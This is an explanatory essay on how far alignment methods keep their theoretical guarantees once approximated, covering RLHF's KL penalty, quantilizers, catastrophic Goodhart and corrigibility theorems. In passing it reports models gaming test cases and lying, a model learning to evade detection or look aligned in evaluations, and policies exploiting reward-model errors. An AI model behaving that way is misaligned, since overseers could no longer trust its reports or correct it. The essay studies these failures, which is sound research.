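# How much of their theoretical justification alignment methods keep once they are approximated

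## What a guarantee is and how approximation can change it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend. Many of their methods started as ideals that nobody can run, because they require, for example, a judge who never errs or thousands of training runs of a large model. Engineers run an approximation instead. The proofs and arguments for a method are about the ideal, and how much of them carries over to the approximation varies a good deal between methods.

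### Training on human feedback

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next fragment of a text, given everything before it. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: teaching the model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

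For the instruction step, developers train on examples of good answers. They then set aside a frozen copy, the reference model. Next, people read a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, which makes a preference pair. The reward model is a second network that learns from these pairs to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

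$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last step the model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference model and writes answers, which the reward model scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score stands in for, and the two come apart wherever the reward model has picked up a mistake. If the people choosing had a weakness for long answers, the policy will learn to pad. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement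 Learning*, a textbook, explains that a policy which maximises the learned reward alone ends up exploiting such errors. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the reference model, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where β sets the price of drifting. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single prompt it is

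$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

and the training objective averages this over prompts. In words: take the outputs that the policy itself produces, ask of each how many times likelier it is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often and the policy gives 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is then 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models agree and never negative. It is also lopsided: with the two models swapped, the same example gives 0.51.

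### Guarantees and their assumptions

A guarantee is a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, then the method has this property". Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, runs the model on each, and finds no harmful answer. Elementary probability then guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the model answers harmfully on fewer than about one prompt in 1,000, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no harmful answer in 3,000 would be below 5%. This assumes that the draws are independent, that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and that whoever checked the answers recognised every harmful one. If users start sending different kinds of prompts next month, the proof will still be correct, but it won't apply to those prompts.

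Relaxing a method means replacing part of the ideal with something a developer can compute or afford. Developers do this in four ways.

Developers can replace the objective. They want a chatbot to give answers that people would endorse on reflection, but no program computes whether an answer meets that standard, so RLHF maximises a reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

Developers can estimate a quantity instead of computing it. The sum in the KL formula runs over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments and answers 100 fragments long, that is roughly 10^470 terms, so they draw some answers from the policy and average the log-ratio over those.

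An approximation can replace the judge, for example by using a language model to score answers against written principles when the original scheme had a careful person read each answer.

People can also leave a method unchanged but use it where one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm, provably converges to the best behaviour if it keeps a separate table entry for every action in every situation, tries each of them endlessly, and shrinks its updates at a suitable rate. Modern systems replace the table with a neural network. Bista lists as a pitfall the belief that convergence with a table carries over to neural networks.

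After any of these changes, the original guarantee can meet one of four fates:

- It survives with an error bound. The sampled estimate of the KL divergence is of this sort: under mild conditions its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so half the error costs four times the sampling.
- It survives for a different claim. A proof that an algorithm maximises expected reward still holds when a reward model supplies the reward, but it has become a proof about the reward model's score.
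- It survives under conditions that someone can check. The bound from 3,000 clean prompts extends to a new group of users if they send the same mix of prompts, and a developer can go and compare.
- It is lost, and the method rests on test results alone. Q-learning with a neural network often works very well, and the reason to expect it to work next time is that it worked before.

Neither the kind of relaxation nor its size determines what happens to the guarantee. A method can come very close to an ideal and still share few of its merits.

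Most of the evidence comes from four families of methods. The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference model in the hope that the proxy reward stays reliable there, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but trains on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had been given more or less weight, without retraining the model. Constitutions are written sets of principles that a language model uses to critique, revise or score outputs in place of human graders. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and the original arguments for the method assume abilities that real debaters and judges may lack.

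### The theory-practice gap

Buck Shlegeris's 2021 essay *The theory-practice gap* describes part of this problem by comparing the capabilities of several hypothetical AI systems. The most capable is the "unaligned benchmark", a system trained for capability alone, with no idea how it thinks. Shlegeris ranks the best system that known alignment strategies could produce in theory below it. Most strategies confine an AI system to plans and reasoning that people can follow, at least with AI assistance, and some powerful ideas may lie beyond that. Optimists expect to recover some of the lost capability through what he calls empirical generalisation, the hope that good behaviour learned where people can check it will persist where they cannot. What engineers actually manage to build will be less capable still, and this last shortfall is the theory-practice gap.

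Shlegeris gives several causes for it. Human feedback is inconvenient to collect and needs constant quality control. The most competitive way to build a powerful system might not fit the training scheme. For example, if it turned out to be a simulated evolution of competing creatures, there would be no obvious place to insert a trusted reward signal. And some questions that an overseer needs to answer, such as whether any input makes the system do the wrong thing, may be NP-hard. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as they grow, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Shlegeris points to RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A system could behave well until it sees the factors, and an overseer who cannot produce them cannot test for this.

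Rohin Shah, summarising the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, described two gaps: one between what alignment proposals could achieve in theory and what developers would get without them, and another between the proposals in theory and their actual implementations. Shah added that the line between the two is fuzzy, and disagreed about where computational hardness belongs. Shlegeris had counted it as an implementation problem, whereas Shah would have counted it against the theory. Another reader agreed with Shah, arguing that a strategy which stalls on hard problems is failing at its theoretical best. Shlegeris had classed hardness under implementation because he wanted to show that the proposals fall short even if no hard instances arise, and he didn't want hardness to distract from that point.

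Whether approximation weakens a guarantee depends on what the ideal method assumes. If a proof assumes an overseer with unlimited computation, the proof is sound, and the loss occurs when a developer substitutes an overseer with limited computation. That is a relaxation, and it supports Shlegeris's placement. If the proof already assumes a limited overseer and still fails on hard questions, there was no guarantee to lose. A commenter in the discussion raised a stronger objection, that the columns measure capability when they should measure alignment with human goals. Relaxing a method can make a system less useful, or it can leave the system just as useful but remove the grounds for trusting it, and only the loss of usefulness makes a column shorter.

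### Worst cases and tested averages

Guarantees also differ in how much they cover. An average-case guarantee bounds how often, or how badly, a system fails over a stated distribution of inputs, while a worst-case guarantee bounds the failure on every input in a stated set. A system that fails on one input in a million can meet a strict average-case guarantee, and it will pass 100 random tests 99.99% of the time, but it violates any worst-case guarantee that rules out failure on a set containing that input.

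The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, builds its programme around refusing to infer unseen behaviour from seen behaviour. On this view, low loss on a hundred random inputs does not justify concluding that the model's average loss is low. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton explains why tiny failure probabilities matter in practice. Sampling may find no failures, but a probability too small to notice can rise a great deal when the inputs change.

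*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a second 2021 essay by Shlegeris, sorts the possible justifications for this kind of pessimism. One is that something is sometimes optimising against the overseer. If a misaligned AI proposes plans and ten clever people check them for a catch, they can't take comfort in the fact that only a tiny share of possible plans would be disastrous, because the AI is searching for exactly those. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, does not seek out dangerous models, so the risk there depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half of those were safe, the odds would be even. Cryptographers plan for the worst case even when they don't expect it, because a scheme that keeps messages private when someone reads every packet also works when nobody does.

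Geoffrey Irving, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, distrusts tested behaviour partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Irving said the team had trained Sparrow to avoid racist statements, mostly when answering factual questions, and that this worked fairly well. After they also trained it on poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote very racist poems. Irving expects a larger change of this kind when systems surpass human ability, because no current data comes from beyond that point. One old model is weak evidence for this, and the interviewer objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they probably do, but thinks developers rely on this too heavily.

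Those who hold the opposing view accept good average test results because developers can repeat the tests. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. In the same article, Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. He reasons that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. The record so far gives this some support. Leike's January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, lists early failures that happened in the open: Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Boaz Barak's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough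 to match the higher stakes. Shah argued more modestly in 2021 that a technique might well fail in some exotic circumstances, but a system may never meet them, or its developers may retrain it first. A commenter replied that the most valuable work for a very advanced AI would itself be exotic compared with its training.

Repetition helps only if the failures are visible, and Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, doubts that they always will be. In *Returning to ARC*, he points out that penalties for bad behaviour can produce a model that behaves well or one that tries harder not to get caught, and that an AI whose only goal was wide deployment would look aligned in every evaluation. His personal guess is that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before broadly superhuman AI. He adds that in many of the remaining cases the methods could work in principle but the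 implementation would still fall short.

No one in this debate has a worst-case guarantee for a large neural network. One of ARC's best results is an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, but its error bound is an average over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights are not random. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and colleagues launched in June 2026, wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training protocol converges to an acceptably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough data and training time. It plans to prove these under assumptions about the training process, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, even if they never strictly hold.

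## When a method close to the ideal shares its merits

Resolution is meant to bring real training close to assumptions that it may never strictly meet. Most approximate methods similarly rely on the hope that something close to the ideal will be nearly as good. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have studied this inference, and it fails even in some cases where it looks safe.

### Limits and the cases near them

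The ideal behind an alignment method is often the endpoint of a sequence with ever more data, more computation or a better judge. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two uses of such endpoints. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. An idealisation is a different system, real or fictitious, whose properties inexactly describe the system under study. For a stone falling through thin air, the formula v = gt is an approximation because it ignores drag. A stone falling in a vacuum is an idealisation, and the formula describes its fall exactly.

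Norton uses solid geometry to show that a limit does not always supply an idealisation. Cutting a sphere of radius 1 in half and inserting a cylinder between the halves makes a capsule. As the capsule gets longer, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder of radius 1. Stretching the same sphere into a longer and longer ellipsoid gives the same infinite cylinder as the limit, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ratio does not approach 2 because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, however long it gets, even though its middle looks more and more like the cylinder. In other cases there is no limiting object. A sphere's ratio is 3/r, which falls to zero as the radius r grows, but an infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and there are no such points.

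A proof about a judge with unlimited time is like a fact about the infinite cylinder. It applies to judges with a lot of time only if the property in question converges to its limiting value, and that convergence needs its own proof. Resolution aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are more useful here because they describe what happens as data and training grow. But without a rate of convergence, nobody can use them to work out how much data is enough.

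### The second best

Economics has a version of this problem. Under stringent conditions, perfectly competitive markets reach an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Real markets don't meet those conditions, and in 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that the obvious policy of getting as close to perfect competition as possible can make the outcome worse. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reconstructs their proof and points out that it concerns optimisation in general.

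Suppose someone wants to maximise F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which F and G change when xᵢ alone changes. At the optimum,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n} \quad \text{for every } i < n$$

The left side is the rate at which one can swap xᵢ for xₙ without losing value, and the right side is the rate at which the constraint permits the swap. If something blocks the first condition and forces F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1, then at the best point still within reach, each of the other conditions gains a correction factor. This factor depends on how the variables interact and equals 1 only in special cases. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that the other conditions in their original form, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

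A simpler example with two settings, x and z, leads to the same conclusion. Let the value of a plan be 10 − 10(x − z)² − (x − 1)². The ideal is x = z = 1, which has a value of 10. If z is stuck at 0, keeping x at its ideal value of 1 gives a value of 0, while moving x to 0 gives 9, because matching the two settings matters more than keeping x at 1.

Philosophers have since cited the theorem against nearly any appeal to closeness to an ideal, and Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, think they do this too often. The theorem shows that getting closer to the ideal isn't always better, but in many cases it is. The theorem also assumes smooth functions and interacting variables. Hammerton and Patra compare two patients. One has a sprained ankle and dry eyes, and should take either remedy if the pharmacy has only one. The other needs one pill for a heart condition and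 another to control the first pill's debilitating side effects, and may do badly on the heart pill alone.

Being close to the ideal can also bring no benefit when the payoff jumps at a threshold. In another of their examples, a government pays $1,000 into the pension of anyone who contributes at least $1,000. A saver who has only $900 and contributes all of it is very near the recommended amount but gets nothing from the government. If the government instead matched every dollar up to $1,000, contributing the $900 would be the right choice.

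Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that if total value is a sum of separate goods, and more of each good is always better, then the best achievable state is plausibly also the closest to the ideal, as long as closeness is measured in those goods. Both conditions matter. For example, a feature might be most valuable at 7 but, if only levels below 6 are possible, most valuable at 2. Choosing 5.9 because it is closer to 7 would then be a mistake.

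Alignment methods often fail Schwarz's first condition because their parts interact. In RLHF, for example, a developer with a flawless reward model would do best to drop the KL penalty and simply maximise the reward. Real reward models have errors, so developers deliberately depart from this ideal recipe and keep the penalty.

### Approximation and computational cost

The usual reason to approximate is that the ideal takes too many resources, but an approximation doesn't automatically take fewer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij's *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* raised this point with cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian, meaning that it weighs hypotheses by the rules of probability. Exact Bayesian inference is often NP-hard, and the modellers usually replied that the brain only approximates it.

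Kwisthout and colleagues test the reply on a problem called the most probable explanation. The input is a set of observations, a set of hypotheses and a network recording how they depend on each other. The task is to mark each hypothesis true or false so that the combination is as probable as possible. With 30 hypotheses there are about a billion combinations. Finding the most probable one is NP-hard. Finding one whose probability is close to the highest is also NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the threshold between 0 and 1.

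Modellers may find it hard to believe that approximation alone does not make a problem tractable, since their approximate algorithms often run quickly and do well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these algorithms succeed on some inputs, while the theory is meant to cover all of them. For instance, even the exact answer is tractable to compute if the network of dependencies is sufficiently tree-like. Restricting the inputs makes the problem tractable, so a developer who relies on such a restriction has to say what it is and check that real inputs satisfy it.

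In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) asks what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with three possible interpretations. The same question arises when someone describes a trained model as an approximation to an ideal reasoner. The description means little unless they specify which outputs are close, on which inputs, and by what measure.

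### Moving towards coherence

The theory of belief also provides a good positive case. Credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, credences in A and not-A must add up to 1. Real people are never perfectly coherent, but Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that they should still be approximately coherent, and measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* summarises the main result of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, which is that from any incoherent starting point, some move towards coherence is guaranteed to make a person's credences more accurate and reduce their exposure to Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person considers fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Konek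 thinks Staffel's argument needs a small change.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The Brier loss, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Here it is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.50 in either case. Moving halfway there, to (0.55, 0.55), reduces the loss to 0.505. Betting losses shrink too. At 0.6 each, this person would pay 60 cents for a bet worth $1 if A is true and another 60 cents for a bet worth $1 if A is false, and so be certain to lose 20 cents. The certain loss falls to 10 cents at 0.55 each and to zero at 0.5.

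Coherence alone doesn't bring this benefit. The pair (0.9, 0.1) is also coherent, but its loss is 0.02 if A is true and 1.62 if A is false. Moving there from (0.6, 0.6) could triple the loss.

| Credences in A and not-A | Loss if A is true | Loss if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Geometry explains the difference. On a graph with one axis for each credence, the coherent pairs form a straight line, and the two possible truths, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both lie on it. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is the squared distance to the nearest point on the line, 0.02, plus the squared distance from that point to the truth, 0.50. Moving straight to the line removes the 0.02 and leaves the 0.50 unchanged whichever truth holds, while moving along the line brings the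 credences closer to one truth and further from the other. The guaranteed gain is small, and it exists because the same squared distance measures both incoherence and inaccuracy.

Closeness to the ideal may also not last. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, shows that Bayesian updating can leave an incoherent person less coherent than before, depending on what they learn. For example, a forecaster might have a credence of 0.2 in rain tomorrow, 0.12 in rain with wind and 0.12 in rain without wind, so that the parts exceed the whole by only 0.04. If it rains, the forecaster divides by 0.2 and arrives at 0.6 for wind and 0.6 for no wind, an excess of 0.2. If the same forecaster had credences of 0.8 in a dry day, 0.4 in a dry day with wind and 0.4 in a dry day without wind, a dry day would lead to a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. Babic concludes that comparisons of how rational two incoherent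 people are depend too much on luck. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, adds that past a certain point, changes to a person's reasoning that raise its expected accuracy often raise its expected incoherence too.

### Two applications to alignment

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a language model will make when a user requests something its developers have restricted. They treat the model as a learner that judges, one text fragment at a time, whether the fragment belongs to the safe response. They want to know Littlestone's dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes on the worst possible sequence. If four candidate responses label two fragments in all four possible ways, an opponent can contradict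 the learner both times, so the dimension is 2.

Pasin Manurangsi and Aviad Rubinstein had proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, assuming a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Spelda and Stritecky infer that a model's alignment can be unpredictable, because nobody can feasibly calculate even a rough mistake bound without full access to the safe responses. They see this as an advantage, since attackers face the same obstacle and can't plan a reliable way to break the model's safeguards.

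Spelda and Stritecky's conclusion goes further than the theorem, which is a worst-case result about all possible sets of responses. Nobody has shown that a real model's safe responses form one of the hard sets. A rough upper bound on the dimension is also easy to find. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so with a million candidates it makes fewer than 20 mistakes. Even the exact dimension would not limit a real model's mistakes, because only an optimal learner is guaranteed to stay within it. Their tests on GPT-4o and a few other models consist of a handful of requests about a single question.

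Recent theorems about corrigibility are closer to what a developer could use. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. The theorems concern an agent with five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent ranks them strictly, with the task last, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. An agent that follows the ranking perfectly is provably corrigible within a formal model, even when the human and the agent have different information. A real agent would make errors in learning the objectives and in planning. The theorems also bound the probability of failure over many steps, and this bound grows linearly with those errors.

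One objection is that strict ranking doesn't work under uncertainty. An agent that maximises expected value will almost always find some tiny difference between actions on its top objective, so the lower objectives will almost never affect its choice. The reply is that the four safety objectives test only the agent's next action, so the agent can satisfy the first completely by waiting for approval, and then move on to the others. That answers the objection for the formal agent, but a language model would still have to learn such tests accurately, and whether today's models can do so efficiently is an open question. Also, no procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay safe forever, although audits over short horizons are feasible.

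### What closeness requires

The corrigibility theorems have the right form because they connect the size of an error to the probability of a bad outcome. Anyone who wants credit for being close to an ideal has to supply a measure d of the distance between the real method and the ideal one, and a bound in that measure on the thing they care about:

$$|\,\text{harm}(\text{real}) - \text{harm}(\text{ideal})\,| \le C \cdot d(\text{real}, \text{ideal})$$

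where C is a known constant. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outputs, gives such a bound with C = 1. If two policies are within 0.01 of each other on some prompt, their chances of giving a harmful answer to it differ by at most one percentage point, whichever answers count as harmful. Other measures need more care. KL divergence, for example, lacks a triangle inequality, so a policy can be near a second model that is near a third and still be far from the third. Averaging also weakens the bound, because two policies whose distance averages 0.01 over all prompts may have nothing in common on one prompt in a hundred.

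## What theorems say about the KL penalty

The KL penalty measures how close a policy is to the reference model on average, which makes it easy to estimate but weak against rare failures. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations penalise KL divergence as of 2026, and alternatives tend to disappear by the next round of research. The mathematics is simple enough to work out which policy is best under the penalty and how often that policy might produce outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

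### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt. Multiply each output's reference probability by e^(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for r(y) and substituting into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

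The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. DPO starts from the same formula.

The equation also covers imperfect training. If a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by ε, its divergence from π* is exactly ε/β. The result therefore still holds under approximation, with an error bound, but it applies only to the reward model's score, not to true reward.

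Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the factor e^(r/β) as the evidence. This explains why a developer might want the penalty even with a perfect reward model, unless they want only the highest-scoring output. Without the penalty, the best policy gives that output every time and loses the reference model's variety. Korbak and colleagues admit that their interpretation gives little guidance on choosing β. It also takes the reward model as given.

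The last point matters because the evidence can be overwhelming. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs and β = 1:

| Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.267 |
| 0.0999 | 1 | 0.272 | 0.080 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 2.203 | 0.653 |

The probability of the rarest output rises from 0.01% to about 65%, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 5.4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The higher probability is a great improvement if the reward of 10 is correct, but if the reward model has made a mistake, about two in three answers now repeat it. Doubling β to 2 would have raised the probability to only 1.4%, so the result depends heavily on a setting that developers choose by trial and error.

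### What a KL limit bounds

Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty into an approximate limit. A fixed β also limits the optimal policy's divergence. If all rewards lie within a range R, that divergence is at most R/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward over the reference policy.

Suppose the reference model produces some kind of output with probability p, the policy produces it with probability q, and the limit is δ nats. Lumping all outputs into "event" and "no event" can only reduce the divergence, so

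$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le \delta$$

The sum q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is never below −ln 2, and the remaining term, −(1 − q) ln(1 − p), is never negative. Therefore

$$q \le \frac{\delta + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

If an event has a reference probability of one in a billion and the KL divergence is limited to 10 nats, the policy's probability of the event is bounded by about 0.52. This bound is nearly exact, because a policy can give the event a probability of 0.516, keep the relative probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged, and have a KL divergence of 10 nats. Guaranteeing that the event stays below 1% would require a limit of about 0.15 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the same guarantee would require a reference probability of around 10^−437.

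Ten nats is not a large divergence for a whole answer, because the total is the sum of the divergences at each step. An answer of 100 tokens reaches 10 nats at only 0.1 nats per token. A KL limit rules out any output to which the reference model gives zero probability, but a neural language model typically gives every possible output a nonzero probability.

### Quantilizers

A stricter rule than a KL limit would cap how much more likely any output can become. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described such an agent, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks the reference's outputs by score, keeps the top-scoring outputs that make up 1/k of the probability, and samples from them in their original proportions. With k = 10, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the reference might do.

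Sampling from the top 1/k of a reference distribution, ranked by score, makes no output, and therefore no risk, more than k times as likely as before. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the work, states that the expected cost of sampling from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of using the reference distribution directly, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. The cost can be anything the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative.

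A quantilizer's divergence from the reference is ln k, so 10 nats corresponds to a k of about 22,000. At that setting, a one-in-a-billion event has a probability of at most about 0.00002. With the same 10 nats, the KL-limited policy could raise the event's probability to 0.52, which is 516 million times its original value. Capping the largest probability ratio also limits the KL divergence, because an average of log-ratios cannot exceed the largest of them. A KL limit does not usefully cap the ratio, however, so replacing the cap with a KL limit gives up the quantilizer's guarantee.

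Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap gets a higher expected score. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality theorem the important part of the work, because RLHF's KL term already keeps policies near a safer one. In practice, the theorem means that a strategy that exceeds the cap on some action is exposed if all the hidden harm lies in that action.

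The guarantee depends on what the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what a designer wants into the stated score and an unstated remainder. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when the remainder can be very bad but only moderately good. If it can also be extremely good, a quantilizer may discard the outputs that provide that benefit, and only plain imitation has any guarantee. *when to use quantilization* considers this unbounded case the right model for a fully general autonomous AI system, whose actions could do enormous good or harm. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, because the factor can compound. Ten decisions, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as under plain imitation.

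Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games in which the stated score differed from the real objective. They beat agents trained only to maximise the score, all of which gamed it. A quantilizer using the top 1% did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game in which the theorem's conditions held. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

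Language model developers already have a method that takes little compute and has a similar cap. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers and a reward model picks one. If the reference model gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance that any of the n answers is bad is at most np. The chosen answer is therefore bad with probability at most np, even if the reward model always scores bad answers highest.

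### Large errors in the reward

The event bound doesn't account for how much reward an event brings. If a rare output has a huge reward, a policy can greatly raise its average reward by producing that output only occasionally, which adds little divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out when this is possible. They write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X, and study how quickly the probability of a large value falls as the value grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at), and light-tailed otherwise.

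If the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of scoring above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, whatever the threshold, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. One output in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. Raising that share to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. Raising the share of rewards above one million from 10^−18 to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the average, but only 0.0003 nats to the divergence. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, making equally rare rewards more common by the same amounts would add the same divergence but raise the average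 by only about 0.2 and 0.0004, so targeting rarer, higher rewards would reduce both the gain and the divergence.

When a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is close to zero, the expected value of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have a very high proxy reward but a true reward no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

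They also prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β shrinks. In the closed-form optimum, the factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the policy's selection for high error doesn't weaken its selection for true reward, which is as strong as if it had been scored on V alone.

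Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, and it is not enough for them to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that meets this weaker condition but is noisy for mediocre outputs and exact for all others. Almost all the extreme scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting outputs above an ever higher threshold still yields mediocre ones.

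Which theorem applies depends on how heavy-tailed the rewards are. "Catastrophic Goodhart" tests this on two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. It scores 30,000 random strings with each model, and uses the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, though the result for the larger model on random strings was ambiguous. The paper also searches for strings that the larger model would overrate. The chat model would almost never write such a string, so a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and it would gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

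This evidence is reassuring about those two models on those texts, but there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, too many for a search to cover, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. However, training may not find the harmful low-divergence policies, because other policies also do well on the objective. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the over-optimisation seen in experiments comes from reward errors that depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

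### A reference model that imitates people

All these bounds compare the policy with the reference model, which is itself an approximation, usually a language model trained to imitate people whose behaviour developers trust. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to the reference model also stays close to those people's behaviour.

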